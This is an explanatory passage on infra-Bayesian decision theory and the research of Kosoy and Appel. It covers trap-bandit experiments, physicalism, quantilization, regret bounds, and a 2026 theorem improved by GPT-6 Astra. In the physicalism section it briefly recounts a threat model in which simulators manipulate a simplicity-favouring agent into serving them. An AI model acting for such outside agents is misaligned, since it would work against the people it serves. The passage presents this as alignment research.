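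Aryal and colleagues next gave the agent two arms to pull. The first gives 1 point with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. Something unknown resets both probabilities every round, so past results don't help the agent choose. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average of 0.4 points a round. If the true probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4, it loses 0.3 points a round compared with someone who knows them. An agent that always pulls the first arm can lose 0.5. But the Bayesian agents in this test were each certain of one extreme case, and Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also choose the second arm.

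They list the continued growth of regret in proportion to the number of rounds as a limitation. Part of this growth comes from their benchmark, which assumes knowledge of the true environment. Appel and Kosoy's benchmark for the same problem is the maximin value of 0.4 a round, and the agent has no regret against it.

The decision theory was tested on a version of Newcomb's problem with $1 in the transparent box and up to $10 in the opaque one. If the predictor is right with probability α, taking one box is worth $10α on average and taking both is worth $(11 − 10α), so taking one box is better when α is above 0.55. The agent switched at this threshold. It had the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so the test did not involve learning.

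The most informative experiment involves a trap. One arm gives 1 point with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, the better arm also has some chance of losing 1,000 points. Each Bayesian agent starts with a specific probability that the world is risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent doesn't assign one.

| Chance that the world is risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile |
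|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than a Bayesian agent whose prior was badly wrong, and exactly as well as one whose prior was right. Letting the Bayesian agent with the bad prior explore, by acting on hypotheses drawn at random from its beliefs, helped little: its catastrophe rate was still 64.5%.

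When nearly every world is safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution leads to a median regret of 39.6, which is 99 times the Bayesian agent's. Each pull of the worse arm loses 0.4 points on average, so this regret is equivalent to 99 such pulls. The agent avoids the better arm in case it is the trap, but it could only have learned that the world was safe by pulling that arm.

All of these problems are small, with few hypotheses and finitely many outcomes. They also have no states, so an action never changes the situation the agent faces next. Aryal and colleagues had begun work on problems with several steps, where an agent must follow a plan from one observation to the next.

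## Sharing the work with other people and with AI, 2021 to 2026

In 2020 Kosoy supplied most of the ideas, while Appel did the writing and much of the proving. Later credits are less complete, and the name at the top of a post may not show who did the work.

### Joint work under one account

The pair's next large project was infra-Bayesian physicalism, a version of the theory in which the agent is part of the physical world. They published it in 2021 as a main post and two posts of proofs. Although all three posts came from Kosoy's account, they declared the article joint work, and they mention in a note on its notation that Appel originally wrote down most of the proofs in a slightly different form.

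A standard agent receives observations and sends out actions as if it stood outside the world. The laws of physics don't single out any observer, so the agent needs "bridge rules" that locate it in the universe and translate, for instance, the state of a camera's atoms into pixels. These rules are complicated, which can mislead the agent. In 2022 Kosoy described to Filan one way this could happen, which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano had raised. Intelligent beings in a simpler universe could simulate the agent and write its observations somewhere that is easy to describe. The simulation would need much simpler bridge rules than the real world, so an agent that favours simple hypotheses might conclude that it lived in the simulation and start doing what the simulators wanted.

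In physicalism, a hypothesis covers both the state of the physical world and the outputs of computer programs. A construction called the bridge transform determines which programs the universe is running, and the agent locates itself by looking for its own source code. Suppose there is only one program, which outputs 0 or 1, and a lamp that is on with probability 0.9 if the output is 0 and 0.2 if it is 1. The bridge transform gives a probability of at most 1 − (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.3 that the universe isn't running the program. If the lamp behaved the same way for both outputs, the limit would be 1, and the program might not be running at all. This works only if the agent's uncertainty about the output is infra-Bayesian. With an ordinary Bayesian hypothesis, the transform implies that more or less every program is always running.

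The proofs establish basic properties, but Kosoy told Filan that the pair had not proved any bound on what a physicalist agent loses while it learns. She thought simple bounds were possible. For example, if an experiment reveals which universe the agent is in without causing any loss, the agent should lose no more than if it had known from the start. She also believed that physicalism could resolve the puzzles of quantum mechanics, but she had mostly just sketched the argument and was completely confident only in some simple special cases.

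The strongest objection to infra-Bayesian physicalism is that it requires the agent to prefer, roughly speaking, that the universe run more programs. This makes the destruction of the universe the worst possible outcome, although people can easily imagine worse ones. A better prover could not fix this problem. When Kosoy reviewed the article about a year later, every solution she knew required accepting something philosophically strange. She had made little progress on the other open problems either, because she had spent most of the year on regret bounds for bandits.

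### Appel's infrafunctions

Appel's *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* (2023) is closer to a solo project. Appel writes in the first person and names no co-author. The Diffractor account also lists the accompanying proofs and a later ten-part series on updateless decision theory.

The post is about why an agent would want to act at random. With an ordinary utility function, a mixture of options is never better than the best option in it, so a capable agent has a reason to rewrite itself to stop randomising. This is a problem for quantilization, a proposal for making agents optimise less aggressively. A quantilizer starts from a reference distribution, such as the actions a person might take, and picks at random from, say, the top 1% of it.

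Appel replaced the set of probability distributions with a set of utility functions, and the agent again judges each option by the worst member. Suppose the agent sees a utility function U, which may be a corrupted version of the true one, V. It knows only that the average size of the error under the reference distribution ν is at most ε. If the agent's own mixture of actions is μ, its guarantee is a case of the following formula:

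$$\min_{\|V-U\|_p \le \varepsilon} \mathbb{E}_{\mu}[V] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{\mu}[U] - \varepsilon \left\| \frac{d\mu}{d\nu} \right\|_q, \qquad \frac{1}{p}+\frac{1}{q}=1$$

The ratio dμ/dν is the agent's probability of taking an action divided by that action's probability under the reference distribution. The exponent p sets how the agent measures the error. When p is 1, the error is a simple average and the penalty depends on the largest ratio. With 100 equally likely reference actions and an ε of 0.01, the whole error could fall on one action and lower its true utility by a full point. An agent that always takes the action that looks best could lose that point, while one that picks at random among the top ten can lose at most 0.1 on average.

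Appel credits this link between worst cases and quantilization to Jessica Taylor and Kosoy, and presents the extension to other values of p as new. The agent favours actions in proportion to how far their utility exceeds a threshold when p is 2, and takes the best action when p is infinite. Appel also gives an update rule for these sets of utility functions. It resembles the 2020 rule, and also requires the agent to know what it would have done in situations that did not arise.

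A commenter objected that Appel had hidden most of the difficulty in the assumption that the error is small, which may be very hard to justify if the reference distribution includes plans for building other powerful optimisers. So by then Appel was choosing problems as well as proving theorems, and facing the same kind of criticism about assumptions that Kosoy's choices attract. Kosoy still wrote the general plan. Her 2023 overview, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, is in the first person and links to Appel's post.

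### Appel as first author

The 2025 paper by Appel and Kosoy lists their names alphabetically, as is common in mathematics, so the order alone doesn't show who did more. But Kosoy opened the forum announcement by stating that Diffractor was the first author, which suggests that Appel made the larger contribution, though neither has published a breakdown.

They wanted to know which classes of hypotheses an agent can learn when each hypothesis is a set of distributions. Dylan Foster and colleagues had studied this question for ordinary hypotheses using a quantity called the decision-estimation coefficient. The idea is that a learner should choose actions that either earn nearly the best reward or help it tell hypotheses apart. One of Appel and Kosoy's versions is:

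$$\min_{p}\,\max_{M}\Big( V_M - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim p}\big[f(a)\big] - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim p}\big[D^2\big(\overline{M}(a)\to M(a)\big)\big] \Big)$$

Here p is the learner's mixture of actions, V_M is the reward that hypothesis M guarantees to someone who knows it, and f(a) is the worst-case reward for action a under the learner's current beliefs M̄. The last term subtracts credit for information, with weight γ. A hypothesis makes the total large if it guarantees much more reward than the learner expects to get and the learner's actions would reveal little about whether it is true.

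The distance D is asymmetric. Suppose the learner believes that an event has a probability between 0.4 and 0.5, while M allows anything between 0.3 and 0.6. The distance from the beliefs to M is zero, because M allows every probability the learner considers possible. The distance from M to the beliefs is positive, because M also allows probabilities that the learner has ruled out.

The main result is an upper and a lower bound on the regret of the best possible learner. The bounds don't meet, so they don't give the exact rate. But together they determine which hypothesis classes can be learned with regret that grows as T raised to some power below 1, where T is the number of rounds.

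Appel and Kosoy got the upper bound by having the learner make its forecasts with an imaginary betting market, much as Kosoy had done for incomplete models years earlier. They added a pessimistic bettor because accurate forecasts can still be too optimistic when the hypotheses are sets. Appel was first author, but the work used Kosoy's earlier technique, so the credit doesn't divide neatly into one person's ideas and the other's proofs.

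Appel and Kosoy improved existing bounds in two special cases. The first is reinforcement learning with S states, A actions and T episodes of H steps each. Ignoring constants and logarithms, they replaced a bound of H²(SAT²)^(1/3) with one of H(S³AT)^(1/2). The new bound is lower once T exceeds S⁷A/H⁶. With 5 actions and 10 steps, that threshold is 50 episodes for 10 states and 6,400 for 20 states. The second case is robust linear bandits, where the bound now grows in proportion to the number of dimensions of the hypothesis class instead of the square of that number.

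Neither bound comes with an efficient algorithm. In the reinforcement learning case, Appel and Kosoy left open whether any learner could achieve regret of order √T in reasonable computing time. An efficient algorithm already existed for a closely related game, but it required the learner to see its opponent's moves. Appel and Kosoy considered this requirement unnatural here, because the opponent represents parts of the world that the learner doesn't understand.

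### Looking for other mathematicians

Meanwhile, Kosoy had been trying to bring in more people. In April 2022, a month after Demski advertised for someone to explain the theory, she posted *Hiring a mathematician to work on the learning-theoretic AI alignment agenda*. The employer was the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER), an Israeli charity on whose board she sat. The job paid between $60,000 and $180,000 a year, and candidates had to have proved non-trivial original theorems.

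Whoever got the job could choose from ten open problems, or propose another direction if Kosoy considered it important enough. They would have to get results "with minimal or no guidance" and write them up. This was a broader role than Appel's in 2020. Kosoy now wanted someone who could work through a problem from start to finish, while she kept the final say on what belonged in the agenda. Few people can do this. When a reader asked who the ideal candidate would be, the answer was Maria-Florina Balcan or Constantinos Daskalakis, both established professors. Another reader pointed out that neither was likely to give up tenure for that salary.

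ALTER hired the mathematician Vadim Weinstein, who was working with Kosoy by the end of 2022. A fund connected to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had provided the money for his post. FTX collapsed that November, and ALTER had to look for other funding. ALTER was excited about potential progress but had no results to announce yet.

In *Infra-Bayesian Logic* (2023), a group of trainees in SERI MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to alignment research with mentors, developed an idea from Kosoy's forum notes. They wanted a formal language for describing infra-Bayesian hypotheses. The length of a description would measure how complex a hypothesis was, and an agent could then favour the simpler ones, as AIXI does.

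In this logic, the trainees represented "and" by the intersection of two sets and "or" by the smallest convex set that contains both. They also wanted the logic to allow statements about statements, which required that small changes in the sets cause only small changes in the result. Intersection doesn't meet this requirement. For example, if two beliefs each place an object at one exact point, they agree completely when the points coincide but share no location when the points are even slightly apart. The trainees tried several kinds of mathematical space and found none that worked. They could not tell whether the obstacle was technical or something deeper. A simpler version, limited to finite sets and without statements about statements, worked and covered all of their examples.

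Kosoy supplied the idea and read drafts, but the trainees had to test whether the definitions were consistent. They published their failed attempts, which saved others from repeating them. Kosoy kept mentoring in the programme and recorded a series of lectures for her trainees on the agenda in the winter of 2024.

Kosoy also tried to expand the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), her research group with Appel. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, she listed the two of them as the whole team and asked for about a year's salary and expenses for a third researcher. They had spent about $400,000 in the previous year. The money came from the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), MIRI, the Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and a donor lottery, and some of it went to Kosoy rather than to the group.

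This time the plan included training the new researcher. Kosoy listed three likely causes of failure: the group might not find anyone suitable, the researcher might not be skilled enough, or the research direction might not work. The funding site Manifund lists the request as unfunded, with nothing raised.

### A theorem improved by an AI model

In October 2026, Kosoy and Vinayak Pathak, a researcher at CORAL, took up the question of efficiency that Appel and Kosoy had left open, though for a simpler class of problems (*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*). Kosoy had already shown that a learner could achieve regret of order √T in robust bandits, but not that a computer could run such a learner in a reasonable time.

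In their version, the possible actions form a ball in a space of any number of dimensions, and so do the possible outcomes. Each hypothesis is a set of linear equations that the average outcome must satisfy, given the action. An adversary chooses any distribution of outcomes whose average satisfies them. Kosoy and Pathak proved that an efficient learner exists for this case, but that several small changes make the problem NP-hard, so it almost certainly has no efficient algorithm. One such change is letting the outcomes form a simplex (a triangle or its higher-dimensional counterpart) instead of a ball. In most of the hard cases, even an agent that already knows the true hypothesis can't efficiently find the best action. Kosoy and Pathak also constructed a case in which finding the best action is easy but learning is still hard.

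They included a statement on their use of AI, so the division of labour is unusually clear. Over a few months they held many brainstorming sessions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and later GPT-6. They proved the hardness results and a regret bound of order T^(2/3) mostly by themselves, and the models helped find relevant literature. They then gave GPT-6 Astra their notes and observations, and it improved the bound to order T^(1/2). For a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, this reduces the bound from 10,000 to 1,000.

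In the T^(2/3) algorithm, the learner repeats each action for a block of n rounds. It keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched ball that contains the combinations of action and average outcome it considers possible, and chooses the action with the best worst case inside it. If the average outcome of a block falls outside, the learner enlarges the ellipsoid. Each enlargement increases the volume by at least a constant factor, so only about log n of them can happen. A block that leads to one may cost up to about n in regret. In the other blocks, random noise costs about 1/√n per round. The total is therefore about

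$$n\log n + \frac{T}{\sqrt{n}}$$

and the best block length is about T^(2/3). For a million rounds, n is 10,000, and both terms come to about 10,000 if one ignores the logarithm.

The improved learner doesn't wait for a block to end. When it scores an action, it considers every possible outcome and adds a penalty, with weight λ, for outcomes that don't fit the ellipsoid. It recalculates the penalty for the average outcome after each round, and once enough evidence has built up, it stops and updates. Each block now costs about λ and each round about 1/λ, for a total of about

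$$\lambda\log T + \frac{T}{\lambda}$$

Setting λ to √T, which is 1,000 in the example, brings both terms down to about 1,000. No learner can beat order √T, so the new bound is the best possible except for logarithmic factors.

Both learners also have to find the action with the best worst case, which means maximizing a minimum. Kosoy and Pathak showed how to turn the minimum into another maximum. For the first learner, this leaves a problem with nine quadratic constraints, regardless of the number of dimensions. An existing algorithm by Daniel Bienstock can solve such problems efficiently to high precision. Almost the same method works for the second learner.

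Kearns and Roth (2026), in *How AI is Changing the Nature of Mathematical Research*, report that AI tools can now write rigorous proofs from high-level sketches, which was much of Appel's job in 2020. GPT-6 Astra did something more creative for Kosoy and Pathak by contributing a new idea, stopping blocks early, rather than a missing detail in the old argument.

The two researchers still chose the question, defined the hypotheses and the regret, and wrote the notes that the model worked from. They also gave it a clear target, which was to close the gap left by Kosoy's earlier √T bound. Nobody has a comparable target when deciding what should count as a hypothesis, or whether physicalism's strange preferences are acceptable.

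Kosoy and Pathak wrote most of the main text themselves, but AI models drafted the proofs in the appendix from their notes and detailed writing guidelines. Over several rounds, the two gave feedback, refined the guidelines and revised the drafts. Because models can do the redrafting, long proofs no longer have to go unedited, as Appel's did in 2020. But Appel had worked through every step of those proofs to write them, whereas someone reviewing a model's draft has to reconstruct the reasoning from the text.

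Apart from this disclosure, neither Kosoy nor Appel seems to have said anything in public in 2026 about using AI for proofs. Appel is not an author of the October paper, but one of its closing open problems is whether its techniques could provide efficient learners for the more general setting of Appel and Kosoy's 2025 work.
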